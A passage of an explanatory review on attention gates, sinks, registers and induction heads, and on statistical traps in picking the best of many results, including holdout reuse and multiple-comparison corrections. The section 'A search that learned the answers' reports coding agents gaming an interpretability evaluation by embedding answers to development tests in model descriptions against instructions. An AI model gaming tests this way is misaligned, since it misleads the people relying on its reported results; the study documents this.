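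| 16 more query heads | 5.953 | 58.5 | not given |
| Separate gate for every number in the output | 5.761 | 60.8 | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 60.1 | 7.3% |
| Gate before attention mixes the tokens | 5.820 | 59.2 | 29.7% |
| Gate limited to values from 0.5 to 1 | 5.900 | 60.1 | 45.1% |

Extra capacity can't explain the gain. The additional query heads add as many parameters as the most detailed gate, 201 million, but lower perplexity by only 0.07, while the gate lowers it by 0.27. One gate per head adds just 1.6 million parameters and achieves most of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues also trained smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens, and narrowed another part of the gated model to keep the sizes equal. Perplexity fell from 6.18 to 6.13 and MMLU rose from 59.1 to 59.6. The main tables give one score per design and don't report variation across seeds,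 so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Removing attention sinks explains much less of the gain than it seems to. A gate that acts on the tokens before attention mixes them achieves more than three quarters of the fall in perplexity, although almost 30% of attention still goes to the first token. A gate limited to values from 0.5 to 1 achieves nearly half of the fall, with the sink almost intact. Even without a gate, rescaling each head's output to a standard size achieves about two thirds of it.

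Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain partly to a limitation of ordinary attention. Each head applies one linear step before it mixes the tokens and another after. Together these are no more expressive than a single linear step, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by 6. Adding a gate or a rescaling between the two steps makes the combination more expressive. Qiu and colleagues also credit gates that are often close to zero, which filter out material irrelevant to the current token.

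Qiu and colleagues set out to study gates because other designs had used them without separating their effect from that of other changes. They examined attention sinks only later, to understand their results. Bondarenko and colleagues had used gates in 2023 to prevent extreme concentrations of attention, but they wanted to make models easier to compress.

Sinks may matter more for long texts. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the ordinary and gated models scored almost the same at that length on RULER, a test of long-context tasks (79.5 and 79.8). When Qiu and colleagues then stretched the models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how they represent position, the ordinary model scored 31.7 and the gated model 58.8. They suggest that the ordinary model relies on sinks that do not adapt to the adjustment, but admit that they have no rigorous explanation. They could have tested this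 by stretching the model that has a gate but keeps much of its sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) adds that neither the model's architecture nor the length of the texts matches what companies now deploy.

### An independent test of the gates

Sun, Canziani and colleagues at New York University repeated the comparison in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), training 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The most detailed gate reduced their measure of sinks from 46.0% to 4.5% but lowered perplexity only from 10.1 to 10.0. With one gate per head, perplexity did not change. The reduction in sinks has replicated much better than the gain in performance. The two studies used different architectures and data, so the gain may depend on the setting.

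In the same experiments, adding an extra normalisation step at the end of each block lowered perplexity further, to 9.8, but left the sinks almost unchanged, at 44.7%.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether heads use sinks as a makeshift gate that responds to the context. If they do, only a real gate that responds to the context should make sinks unnecessary. Gates with fixed values left the sink measure at 41% to 44%, and gates that depended only on a token's position left it at 41%. This is good evidence for the explanation. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that sinks develop during training in models without gates, and much less in gated models, which suggests that gates prevent sinks from forming.

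But better models can have stronger sinks. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a learning rate that was too low gave a perplexity of 11.8 and a sink measure of 18.6%. Doubling the training data lowered perplexity to 9.5 and raised the sink measure to 63.3%. As with steering, a correlation across ordinary models does not predict the effect of changing one, so these runs don't show that engineers should encourage sinks.

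For engineers, the main drawback of gates is that they require a new model, because they can't simply be added to a trained one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes this limitation and adds that different gates are hard to compare because there is no standard evaluation.

### Registers in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Many of these models also have a CLS token, whose final vector summarises the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues investigated stray bright spots in maps of the model's attention. The spots often lay on uninformative patches, such as plain background, where the vectors were unusually long (had a high norm). Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model used these patches to store information about the whole image.

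"Vision Transformers Need Registers" added a few empty tokens, called registers, to the input and trained new models with them. The high-norm patches disappeared in all three model families tested.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) tested both the explanation and the remedy in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* They trained a simple classifier to recognise the content of an image from a single patch token in the largest DINOv2 model. It was right 68.3% of the time with a high-norm token and 50.0% with an ordinary one. When the task was to predict where in the image the patch came from, accuracy was 7.6% with high-norm tokens and 45.5% with ordinary ones. High-norm tokens do seem to hold information about the whole image at the expense of information about their own patch.

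The explanation does not apply to every design. In PVT, which reduces image resolution in stages, ordinary tokens were better than high-norm tokens for recognising the content (69.3% against 63.5%). High-norm tokens also appeared in small models, although Darcet and colleagues had associated them with large ones. Baxevanakis and colleagues still consider the underlying cause an open question.

On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the DINOv2 models with registers were more accurate at all four sizes:

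| Size | Without registers | With registers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.15 | 81.65 | 0.50 |
| Base | 84.33 | 84.71 | 0.38 |
| Large | 86.12 | 86.80 | 0.68 |
| Giant | 86.90 | 87.29 | 0.39 |

Baxevanakis and colleagues found no high-norm patches in the small and base models, even without registers. Yet both gained about as much from registers as the giant model, which has many such patches. Removing high-norm patches therefore can't explain the gain in the smaller models. The researchers also used only one model for each cell of the table, already trained by DINOv2's developers, so some of the difference may be variation between training runs.

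### Registers without retraining

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to separate the effect of moving the high-norm tokens from that of retraining. They looked for neurons (single units in the MLP blocks) that were highly active wherever a high-norm token was about to appear. In one OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in a single layer seemed to cause these tokens to appear.

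To move a high-norm token, they copied each of these neurons' highest activation to a chosen position and set the neuron's activations at all other positions to zero. The high-norm token then appeared at the chosen position. The same procedure with random neurons had little effect, so the result depends on having found the right neurons. They then added an empty token to the input and moved the high-norm activations there, which gave a trained model a register without changing its parameters.

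The table shows results for the large DINOv2 model and an OpenCLIP model. Segmentation divides an image into objects, and its score measures overlap with the correct regions, from 0 to 100. Depth is scored by error, so lower is better.

| Model | Segmentation | Depth error | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, unchanged | 48.2 | 0.387 | 86.3 |
| DINOv2, register added afterwards | 49.1 | 0.378 | 86.3 |
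| DINOv2, trained registers | 49.1 | 0.382 | 86.7 |
| OpenCLIP, unchanged | 40.2 | 0.603 | 77.4 |
| OpenCLIP, register added afterwards | 40.3 | 0.595 | 77.5 |

In DINOv2, moving the high-norm tokens out of the image is enough to produce the whole segmentation gain. It produces none of the ImageNet gain, which must come from training with registers or from chance differences between the two trained models. This fits the results for the smaller models. It also makes sense that moving the tokens would help segmentation, which needs accurate information about every patch, although OpenCLIP gained almost nothing on that task.

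The gains are much larger in tasks that use the model's attention or patch vectors directly. Jiang and colleagues report that finding objects without labels improved by 20 points and attention-based segmentation by 5 points.

The high-norm tokens were part of a computation the model needed, and only its location was a problem. When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, one OpenCLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about gates in vision transformers. Gates removed one type of sink but created many more of another. Of the variants tested, the one that most suppressed this second type did worse on downstream tasks, and the best variant kept some of these sinks.

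### Induction heads

The matching-token heads in Li and colleagues' summariser link a word to its earlier copies. An induction head instead attends to the token that followed an earlier copy. For example, if an article has mentioned "Ana Petrov" and "Ana" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "Petrov" and raises the probability that "Petrov" comes next. It can do this because a head in an earlier layer has added some information about the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Petrov" includes some information about "Ana".

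This discovery influenced the design of state-space models, which process a text without comparing all pairs of tokens. In simplified form, they update a running summary h with each new token x:

hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ.

The summary stays the same size however long the text is, which saves computation. But if a and b are fixed, the model can't adjust how much of each token it keeps. With a = 0.9, the contribution of "Petrov" shrinks to 12% after 20 tokens, as does that of a comma.

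In 2022, Fu, Dao and colleagues tested models on artificial tasks based on induction heads, such as recalling which token had followed a given token earlier in the sequence. Existing state-space models did badly, so the researchers designed H3, a state-space layer that could store recent tokens and compare them with later ones. They reported that H3 solved the artificial tasks and came close to a transformer on ordinary text. A hybrid that kept two attention layers did better than the transformer.

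Later designs often include a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. This supplies the first half of an induction head, because the vector for "Petrov" again contains some information about "Ana". Mamba, a state-space model from 2023, has a short convolution and also lets a and b depend on the current token, so it can store a name with a large b, then preserve it through unimportant words by setting a near 1 and b near 0. Orgad and colleagues say that induction heads directly influenced this feature. Designers have also continued to combine attention with state-space layers, as in Hymba (2024).

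The evidence for the explanation is weaker here than in the other two cases. Success on an artificial task shows that a layer can look up an earlier token, but its score on ordinary text might depend on something else. A better test would compare the real short convolution with one of equal size that mixes in arbitrary earlier tokens. If the explanation is right, the real one should help mainly with repeated names and phrases. It is also hard to know whether the designers needed the discovery because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, gates that control what a network remembers go back to the 1997 LSTM.

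### How often does this approach work?

These cases are well known because they succeeded. Nobody can calculate how often such changes work, because researchers seldom publish a design change that made no difference, and companies have even less reason to. Three successes would be a success rate of 75% if researchers had tried four such changes, but only 1% if they had tried 300.

Citations are an indirect measure of the influence of interpretability research, which Mosbach and colleagues studied in *From Insights to Actions* (2024). According to a summary by Orgad and colleagues, who include Mosbach, other researchers do cite interpretability research, but mostly for its concepts. Most citations do not credit it with a change in training, architecture or evaluation.

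At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. Neither figure is a success rate. Citations can miss unacknowledged influence, and they can exaggerate influence when designers add an interpretability finding as motivation after the fact.

### Sutton's objection

Such changes may also stop helping as models grow. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI systems has repeatedly helped in the short term, but that general methods using more computation eventually worked better. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition.

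Some evidence on patterns forced onto individual attention heads supports him. Raganato and colleagues' fixed patterns improved translation when models were trained on about 100,000 sentences but slightly harmed it when they were trained on millions.

One reply to Sutton's argument is that gates and registers remove an obstacle instead of adding knowledge. A fixed pattern prescribes where a head attends, whereas the model learns when to use a gate to let a head contribute nothing and how to use the empty space a register provides. Such changes leave more to learning, as Sutton recommends, so his argument gives little reason to expect them to fail at scale. The reply is less convincing for short convolutions, which build in the assumption that neighbouring tokens are especially relevant.

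But removing an obstacle helps little if large models can easily get around it. Models learn attention sinks as a workaround on their own, and replacing the sinks with gates hardly improved perplexity in Sun and colleagues' experiments. In Qiu and colleagues' 28-layer models, the gate lowered perplexity by 0.095 after 400 billion tokens and by 0.050 after 3.5 trillion. In a 48-layer model trained on 1 trillion tokens, it lowered perplexity by 0.262. Other training settings also differed between these comparisons, so they don't show how the gain depends on scale.

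## Held-out data and the effect of choosing the best result

Unpublished failures make well-known design changes hard to judge, and choosing the best result causes the same problem within a single study. Even if none of the changes researchers try has any effect, the best-scoring one will usually look like an improvement.

### The best of many useless changes

Suppose that researchers test k changes that have no effect, and that the random errors in the measured scores are independent and normally distributed. On average, the best result then exceeds the true score by

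E(k) = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

standard errors. Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is smaller than x.

| Useless changes tried | Excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess on 1,000 questions at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.6 points |

If researchers test 20 useless changes and pick the best one, it looks 2.7 points better than it is. If they tested that change again on new questions, the average gain would be zero.

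This calculation applies to the steering results of Galichin and colleagues, who screened 46 features on the 500 problems of MATH-500. At 93% accuracy the standard error is 1.1 points, so the best of 46 useless and independent features would look about 2.5 points better than no steering. The best gain they report on that test is 2.2 points. The 2.5-point estimate is too high, because steered versions of one model get many of the same problems right, so their errors are not independent. Still, selection alone could produce a gain of roughly the size they report.

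Variants of one model usually have positively correlated errors, which reduces the apparent gain from choosing the best one. Suppose each useless edit changes whether the model is right on 50 of 1,000 questions, and each change is equally likely to be a correction or a new error. The net change has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7 questions. The best of 20 such edits then looks about 1.3 points better than the original model, instead of 2.7. If the edits tend to change the same answers, as two similar steering strengths would, the apparent gain is even smaller.

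Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many independent attempts would require the same statistical correction as a set of correlated ones. In their scenarios, 27 correlated variants are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones. The relevant correlation is between the scores that researchers report. Five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model had a correlation of about 0.9 across all the questions of two tests, but only 0.46 on the average of the two test scores. The smaller test, with 1,319 questions compared with 14,042 in the other, accounted for 91% of the random variation in the average. A researcher who averages several benchmarks and picks the best variant may therefore be selecting mostly for luck on the smallest benchmark.

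Selection also inflates the top scores in public rankings. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, with results for 173 models. Two models shared first place with 79.2%, a score inflated by an estimated 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

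To estimate the inflation without new data, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew a random sample of the tasks and ranked the models on it. They measured how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on the full set, then scaled the average down to allow for the smaller samples. As a check, they ranked models on half of the tasks and scored the winner on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. A researcher who has kept the results of every variant could use the same method, but it can't account for unrecorded variants.

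### Separating discovery, selection and testing

The more reliable remedy is to measure the gain on examples that weren't used to find or choose the change. In a fictional study of head masking, a researcher has a model that answers 70% of reading questions correctly. She divides 5,200 questions at random.

1. **Discovery, 200 questions.** She looks at attention weights and notices that some heads link a name in the question to the same name in the passage. These heads also give some attention to punctuation, which she suspects is wasted.
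2. **Selection, 1,000 questions.** She masks punctuation in these heads, trying five definitions of a "name-linking" head in four groups of layers. The best of the 20 settings scores 72.6%, compared with 70.0% for the unchanged model.
3. **Written statement.** She writes down the pattern, the exact rule for choosing heads, the layers, the mask and the measure of success. She also writes down what result would count as a failure, and gives a dated copy to a colleague.
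4. **Test, 4,000 questions.** She runs the unchanged model and the chosen version once. The mask corrects 180 answers and breaks 136, a net gain of 44 answers or 1.1 points.

The standard error of this gain is about 0.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.0. The mask probably helps, but the gain to report is 1.1 points, not the 2.6 measured on the selection data. A drop of this size is normal, because the best of twenty useless masks that changed answers equally often would have shown a gain of about 1.7 points on the selection data by chance.

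If the test had shown no gain, the researcher could not adjust the mask and test it again on the same 4,000 questions. Those questions would have become selection data, and she would need new ones for the next attempt. Without the written statement, she could also choose a favorable result by deciding after the test that the mask was meant for questions about people, where the score happened to rise.

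Even a small fresh test is useful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies programs that repeatedly propose new instructions for a language model and keep those that score well on a fixed set of examples. Selecting instructions on 16 examples and then testing the first and last ones on 64 new examples gave a more accurate estimate of the gain than selecting on 64 examples and measuring the gain on those same 64.

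### How information leaks from the test data

A formal split does not help if information from the test data reaches the person choosing the change. The simplest leak occurs when she has already read the test examples. If she remembers that many of the questions are about dates, she may favour heads that attend to numbers, even if she never computes a test score.

Researchers can also tune a layer or strength on the benchmark they report, as Galichin and colleagues did with MATH-500.

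Near-duplicates are harder to notice. Several newspapers may print the same agency report with small changes. If one copy is in the selection data and another in the test data, the test partly reuses the data used for selection. Dividing the data by story, instead of by article, prevents this. Code can likewise be divided by project instead of by file.

The base model's original training data may also have included the benchmark. A change that helps the model recall memorised text could then raise its score without improving its answers to unfamiliar questions. Comparing the modified model with the base model doesn't rule this out, even though both were trained on the same questions. The safest check is to test both models on questions written after the developers collected the training data.

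Looking through results without keeping a record is a less obvious form of selection. Suppose a person scrolls through pictures of 144 attention heads and stops at one that seems to behave differently when the model is wrong. The person has computed no scores and may remember examining only that head. But a different head might have stood out with other examples, so the choice depends on the data, just as it would if a program had ranked all 144 heads. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths, because a researcher who performs a single test may still have had many to choose from.

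Researchers can't reliably count afterwards how many times they looked at the data, so a correction based on the number of comparisons will usually be too small. A single test of the chosen head on fresh data gives an unbiased estimate of its effect, however many heads the researcher considered.

### When one result suggests the next idea

The calculation for the best of k changes assumes that the researchers fixed all k changes in advance. Usually they choose each change after seeing how earlier ones scored. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows, in an experiment on pure noise, that the held-out score can then greatly overstate accuracy.

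One simulation used 10,000 random variables and a label decided by coin flips, with 10,000 examples in the training set and another 10,000 in the holdout set. A simulated analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was not too close to zero. She then took the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set and let them vote on the label. No method can predict a coin flip, so the true accuracy was 50%, but the vote scored over 63% on the holdout set.

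Each variable that passed the check had happened to agree with the holdout labels slightly more often than random guessing would, and the vote combined 500 such variables. An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake by removing attention heads one at a time, noting which removals raised a benchmark score, then removing all of those heads and reporting the score on the same benchmark.

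Combining lucky results inflates a score much faster than picking the best one. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on competitions in which a participant submits random answers, keeps every submission that scores at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 400 random submissions and 4,000 yes/no labels, the best submission would score about 52.3%. The vote would score about 57% on those labels but still 50% on any others. In general, with n test examples, the possible error grows with √(log k/n) for k changes fixed in advance, and with √(k/n) when an analyst combines earlier results in this way.

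### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a way to consult the same holdout set many times. The analyst can study the training set freely, but only a program called Thresholdout has access to the holdout set. In the head-masking study, the discovery and selection questions would serve as the training set. Whenever the analyst wants to check a version of the model, the program follows these steps:

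1. It computes the version's accuracy on both sets.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two figures roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and deducts 1 from a fixed budget.
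5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

For example, if a version scores 74.0% on the training set and 72.5% on the holdout set, the program would normally return 74.0%. If it scores 81.0% and 71.3%, the program might return 71.6% and reduce the budget. Because of the noise, each answer depends very little on any single holdout example, so the analyst can't gradually fit a model to the quirks of the holdout set.

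With probability at least 1 − β, where β is the failure probability, every answer is within a tolerance τ of the true value, provided that the holdout examples are independent draws and there are enough of them. This guarantee holds while the number of versions whose training scores are off by more than τ/2 stays below the budget. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks, so if most of the training scores are accurate, many more checks need only a slightly larger holdout set.

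However, the proof requires an impractically large holdout set. For 1,000 checks, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, it requires about 17 million examples. Dwork and colleagues describe settings this strict as unsuitable for direct use. They used much looser settings in their own experiment, with 10,000 holdout examples, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63%. For an ordinary benchmark of 1,000 questions, the method is therefore a sensible precaution but provides no useful guarantee.

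### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler rule, the Ladder, for competitions such as those on Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a minimum amount. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

Suppose the step is 1 point and the best score so far is 70%. A submission that scores 70.6% leaves the display at 70%, so the team can't tell whether it did slightly better or much worse. A submission that scores 71.3% changes the display to 71%, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest step. The display can change only about 100 times, however many submissions the team makes, so the team learns too little about the hidden labels to exploit them.

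The Ladder guarantees that the displayed score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far. After k submissions on n examples, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Unlike Thresholdout, the Ladder gives no accuracy estimate for unsuccessful submissions. The bound is loose for small test sets. With 20 submissions and 1,000 examples, it is around 20 percentage points before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

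In practice the Ladder does better than the bound. Blum and Hardt tested a version that calculates its step size from the data, counting an improvement only if it exceeds the standard error of the difference from the previous best. Under the majority-vote attack, its error was no larger than that expected by chance from picking the best of k random submissions, while scores on Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's system.

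Later papers found weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves a bound in which the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a flaw that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small. A researcher working alone can still use the main idea by ignoring any improvement smaller than its standard error.

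### How much harm reuse does in practice

In 2019, two large studies of older models found that repeated use had harmed popular benchmarks less than many people had feared. The theory suggests that this use should have made the benchmarks unreliable long ago.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for almost a decade. They followed the original instructions for collecting and labelling the images as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

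Recht and colleagues divide such a fall in accuracy into three parts: the effect of past tuning on the old test set, any difference between the two populations of images, and sampling error in the new set. Sampling error was only about 1 point. Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. They should have lost the most if past tuning explained the rest of the fall, because their designers had had more time to adapt to the old test. On ImageNet, AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so the gap between them grew from 26.4 to 28.2 points. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably a little harder, and that most of the progress was real.

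Small differences were less stable. On the old ImageNet test, the leading model was 0.4 points ahead of the fourth-place model, but on the new test both scored 72.2%. Many gains from interpretable patterns are about this size.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle ranks teams publicly on one part of the test data during a competition and on another, private part at the end. The two scores usually agreed well, and among the best submissions they typically differed by less than 1 point. Most of the exceptions had unusual data. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people, so its effective sample size was much smaller than 4,000. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move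 together.

Deliberate tuning can still do harm. In a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth in the final ranking.

Overfitting may be mild partly because most people use a test set roughly as the Ladder does, checking only whether a new model clearly beats the old one. Another possible reason is that models tend to be similar, which gives them fewer independent chances to score well by luck. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If models of the same accuracy made unrelated errors, the figure would be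 62%.

The evidence from language-model leaderboards is less reassuring. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. It reports that a few companies could test several variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead expected to win about 64% of votes. In experiments on the real site, choosing among identical or nearly identical models also raised the score. Yang and Chen cite a case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release.

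These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because the 2019 studies mostly compare models that differ by several points, and selection luck of a point or less rarely changes their order. Current competing models are often separated by much smaller margins. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbours on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that 391 of the differences lacked statistical support even before any correction for selection. A claimed half-point gain from an interpretable pattern is much more like these small differences than like the progress from AlexNet to later models.

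### A search that learned the answers

Automated research makes it easier to pick the best of many results, because a program can try hundreds of versions. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write new kinds of statistical model for predicting numbers from tables. The agents produced 467 models in nine runs and tried to make them both accurate and interpretable.

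A model counted as interpretable if GPT-4o, after reading only the model's printed description, could answer questions such as what the model predicts for a certain input or which variable matters most. Singh and colleagues wrote 200 such tests and randomly chose 43 that the agents could use during the search. The other 157 remained hidden from the agents.

Some models scored well on the 43 tests and much worse on the hidden ones. Singh and colleagues inspected these models and found that their printed descriptions often contained answers to the development tests, although the instructions had forbidden this. The problem was most prominent in the run where Codex used its highest reasoning setting. Among the remaining models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.65, which somewhat overstates how well the scores agree because the calculation leaves out the models that fell the most.

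The sharp falls were in interpretability scores, not predictive accuracy. Selection could also have inflated accuracy, because the agents saw results on the same 65 datasets after every attempt. Singh and colleagues therefore tested the 103 models from one Claude run on 16 new datasets, and report that the best of them still combined accuracy and interpretability better than standard methods. This test did not include the Codex run with the most prominent problem. Three runs with the same agent and effort level, and only minor changes to the prompt, differed about as much as runs with different agents, so a single run is weak evidence of which agent is best.

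### What new datasets, seeds and models add

Testing on a new sample from the same source shows only whether the gain was partly due to luck in the choice of examples. This is the best first check after choosing the best result because everything else stays the same. If the gain disappears, luck is the most likely explanation.

A new dataset also tests whether the pattern depends on how the data was collected. Li and colleagues' rules passed this test, since they also helped on news and Wikipedia collections that weren't used to find them. A failure is harder to interpret, because the original gain may have been luck, or the pattern may be real but help only on the first kind of text. Raw scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable, because one may be harder than the other. Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce ImageNet exactly, and models still scored more than 10 points lower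 on the new test. Researchers therefore need to run the model with and without the pattern on the new dataset, and compare that gain with the original one.

The training seed sets the random starting point of training, and a lucky seed can produce a gain that no number of test questions can rule out as luck. Training both versions again with several seeds shows whether the change helps in general. For a change to a finished model, such as steering, retraining may be impractical, and new seeds then vary only the wording of the model's answers.

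Testing the pattern on another model shows how general it is, but researchers have to find the relevant heads again, because head 7 in layer 9 of one model doesn't correspond to head 7 in layer 9 of another. The written statement should therefore give a rule for finding the heads without looking at test scores, such as a minimum share of attention on copies of the same name. A model from a different developer is a stronger test, because models from the same family may share a peculiarity of their training, as the Qwen models did when random training signals raised their scores.

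## Correcting for many comparisons and measuring noise

Sometimes researchers may want to test several versions, or may have no fresh data left to test the one they chose. They then have to allow for the number of tests when they judge the best result.

### Counting the comparisons

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the change has no effect. By convention, a result is called significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so about 5% of changes with no effect pass the test.

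Suppose researchers steer a model at each of its 32 layers, with 10 directions and 5 strengths. That makes 1,600 tests. If none of the changes has any effect, about 80 results will still be significant at the 5% level. Roughly 40 of them will look like improvements and 40 like harm.

The family of comparisons consists of every test whose result the researchers could have chosen to report. If they also tried three patterns, two metrics and four datasets, and would have reported a gain on any combination, the family has 1,600 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 38,400 tests, and about 1,920 would be significant by chance. Abandoned attempts count too, because the researchers would have reported them if they had worked.

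Researchers don't need to correct for every result they report. If they name one metric and one dataset in writing before the test, they can report the others for information without correcting for them. They also don't need to correct for the number of datasets if they claim a gain only when all four show one, since luck is less likely to produce a gain on all four than on a single dataset.

Overlapping analyses make the count less clear. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use an effective number of independent analyses, m. If each has a probability γ of looking convincing when there is nothing to find, and no information leaks from the test data, the probability that at least one looks convincing is

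1 − (1 − γ)^m.

With their illustrative values of γ = 0.02 and m = 20, this comes to 33%.

### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. It controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of even one false positive among all the tests. With 1,600 tests, the threshold is about 0.00003, so a gain has to be about 4.2 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 2.0.

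Holm's method controls the same error rate and is slightly less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1), 0.05/(m − 2) and so on, where m is now the number of tests. It stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Any result that passes Bonferroni also passes Holm, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. For m tests and a target rate of 5%, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05·k/m, then accepts the results with the k smallest p-values.

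The table applies all three to ten p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
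| 8 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Six results pass without a correction, two with either Bonferroni or Holm, and five with Benjamini–Hochberg. The third result would still have passed Benjamini–Hochberg if its p-value had been 0.016, above its own limit, because the fifth p-value is below its limit.

Holm is the better choice when researchers want to claim that a particular mask improves a model, because one false positive would make the claim wrong. Benjamini–Hochberg is useful for choosing candidates for further testing, where a few false ones do little harm. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version, valid under any correlation, would accept only one of the ten results.

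### Comparing answers in pairs

To get a p-value for a gain in accuracy, researchers can compare the two versions of a model question by question. Suppose a mask corrects 60 of a model's answers to 1,000 questions and makes 40 right answers wrong, a gain of 2.0 percentage points. On the other 900 questions, both versions are right or both are wrong, which favours neither.

If the mask had no effect, the net gain from the 100 changes would have a standard deviation of √100 = 10 answers. The test statistic is

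z = (60 − 40)/√(60 + 40) = 2.0,

with a p-value of about 0.046. An exact calculation, which treats the changes as 100 coin flips, gives 0.057, so the result is borderline even as a single test.

The mask's accuracy gain clearly fails the significance test if the mask was the best of 20 variants. The Bonferroni correction then requires a p-value below 0.0025, or a z-score of about 3.0. With 100 changed answers, the mask would have to correct at least 66 and break the other 34 or fewer.

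### When the tests overlap

Bonferroni is too strict if the variants change many of the same answers. In the extreme case, 20 identical variants amount to one test, but Bonferroni still divides the significance threshold by 20.

Permuting the maximum avoids this problem. The researchers first record, for each question, whether each variant corrected the original answer, broke it or left it as it was. Then they:

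1. Toss a coin for each question. On heads, they reverse the changes that all 20 variants made there, so that corrections become errors and errors become corrections.
2. Compute every variant's net gain and write down the largest.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.

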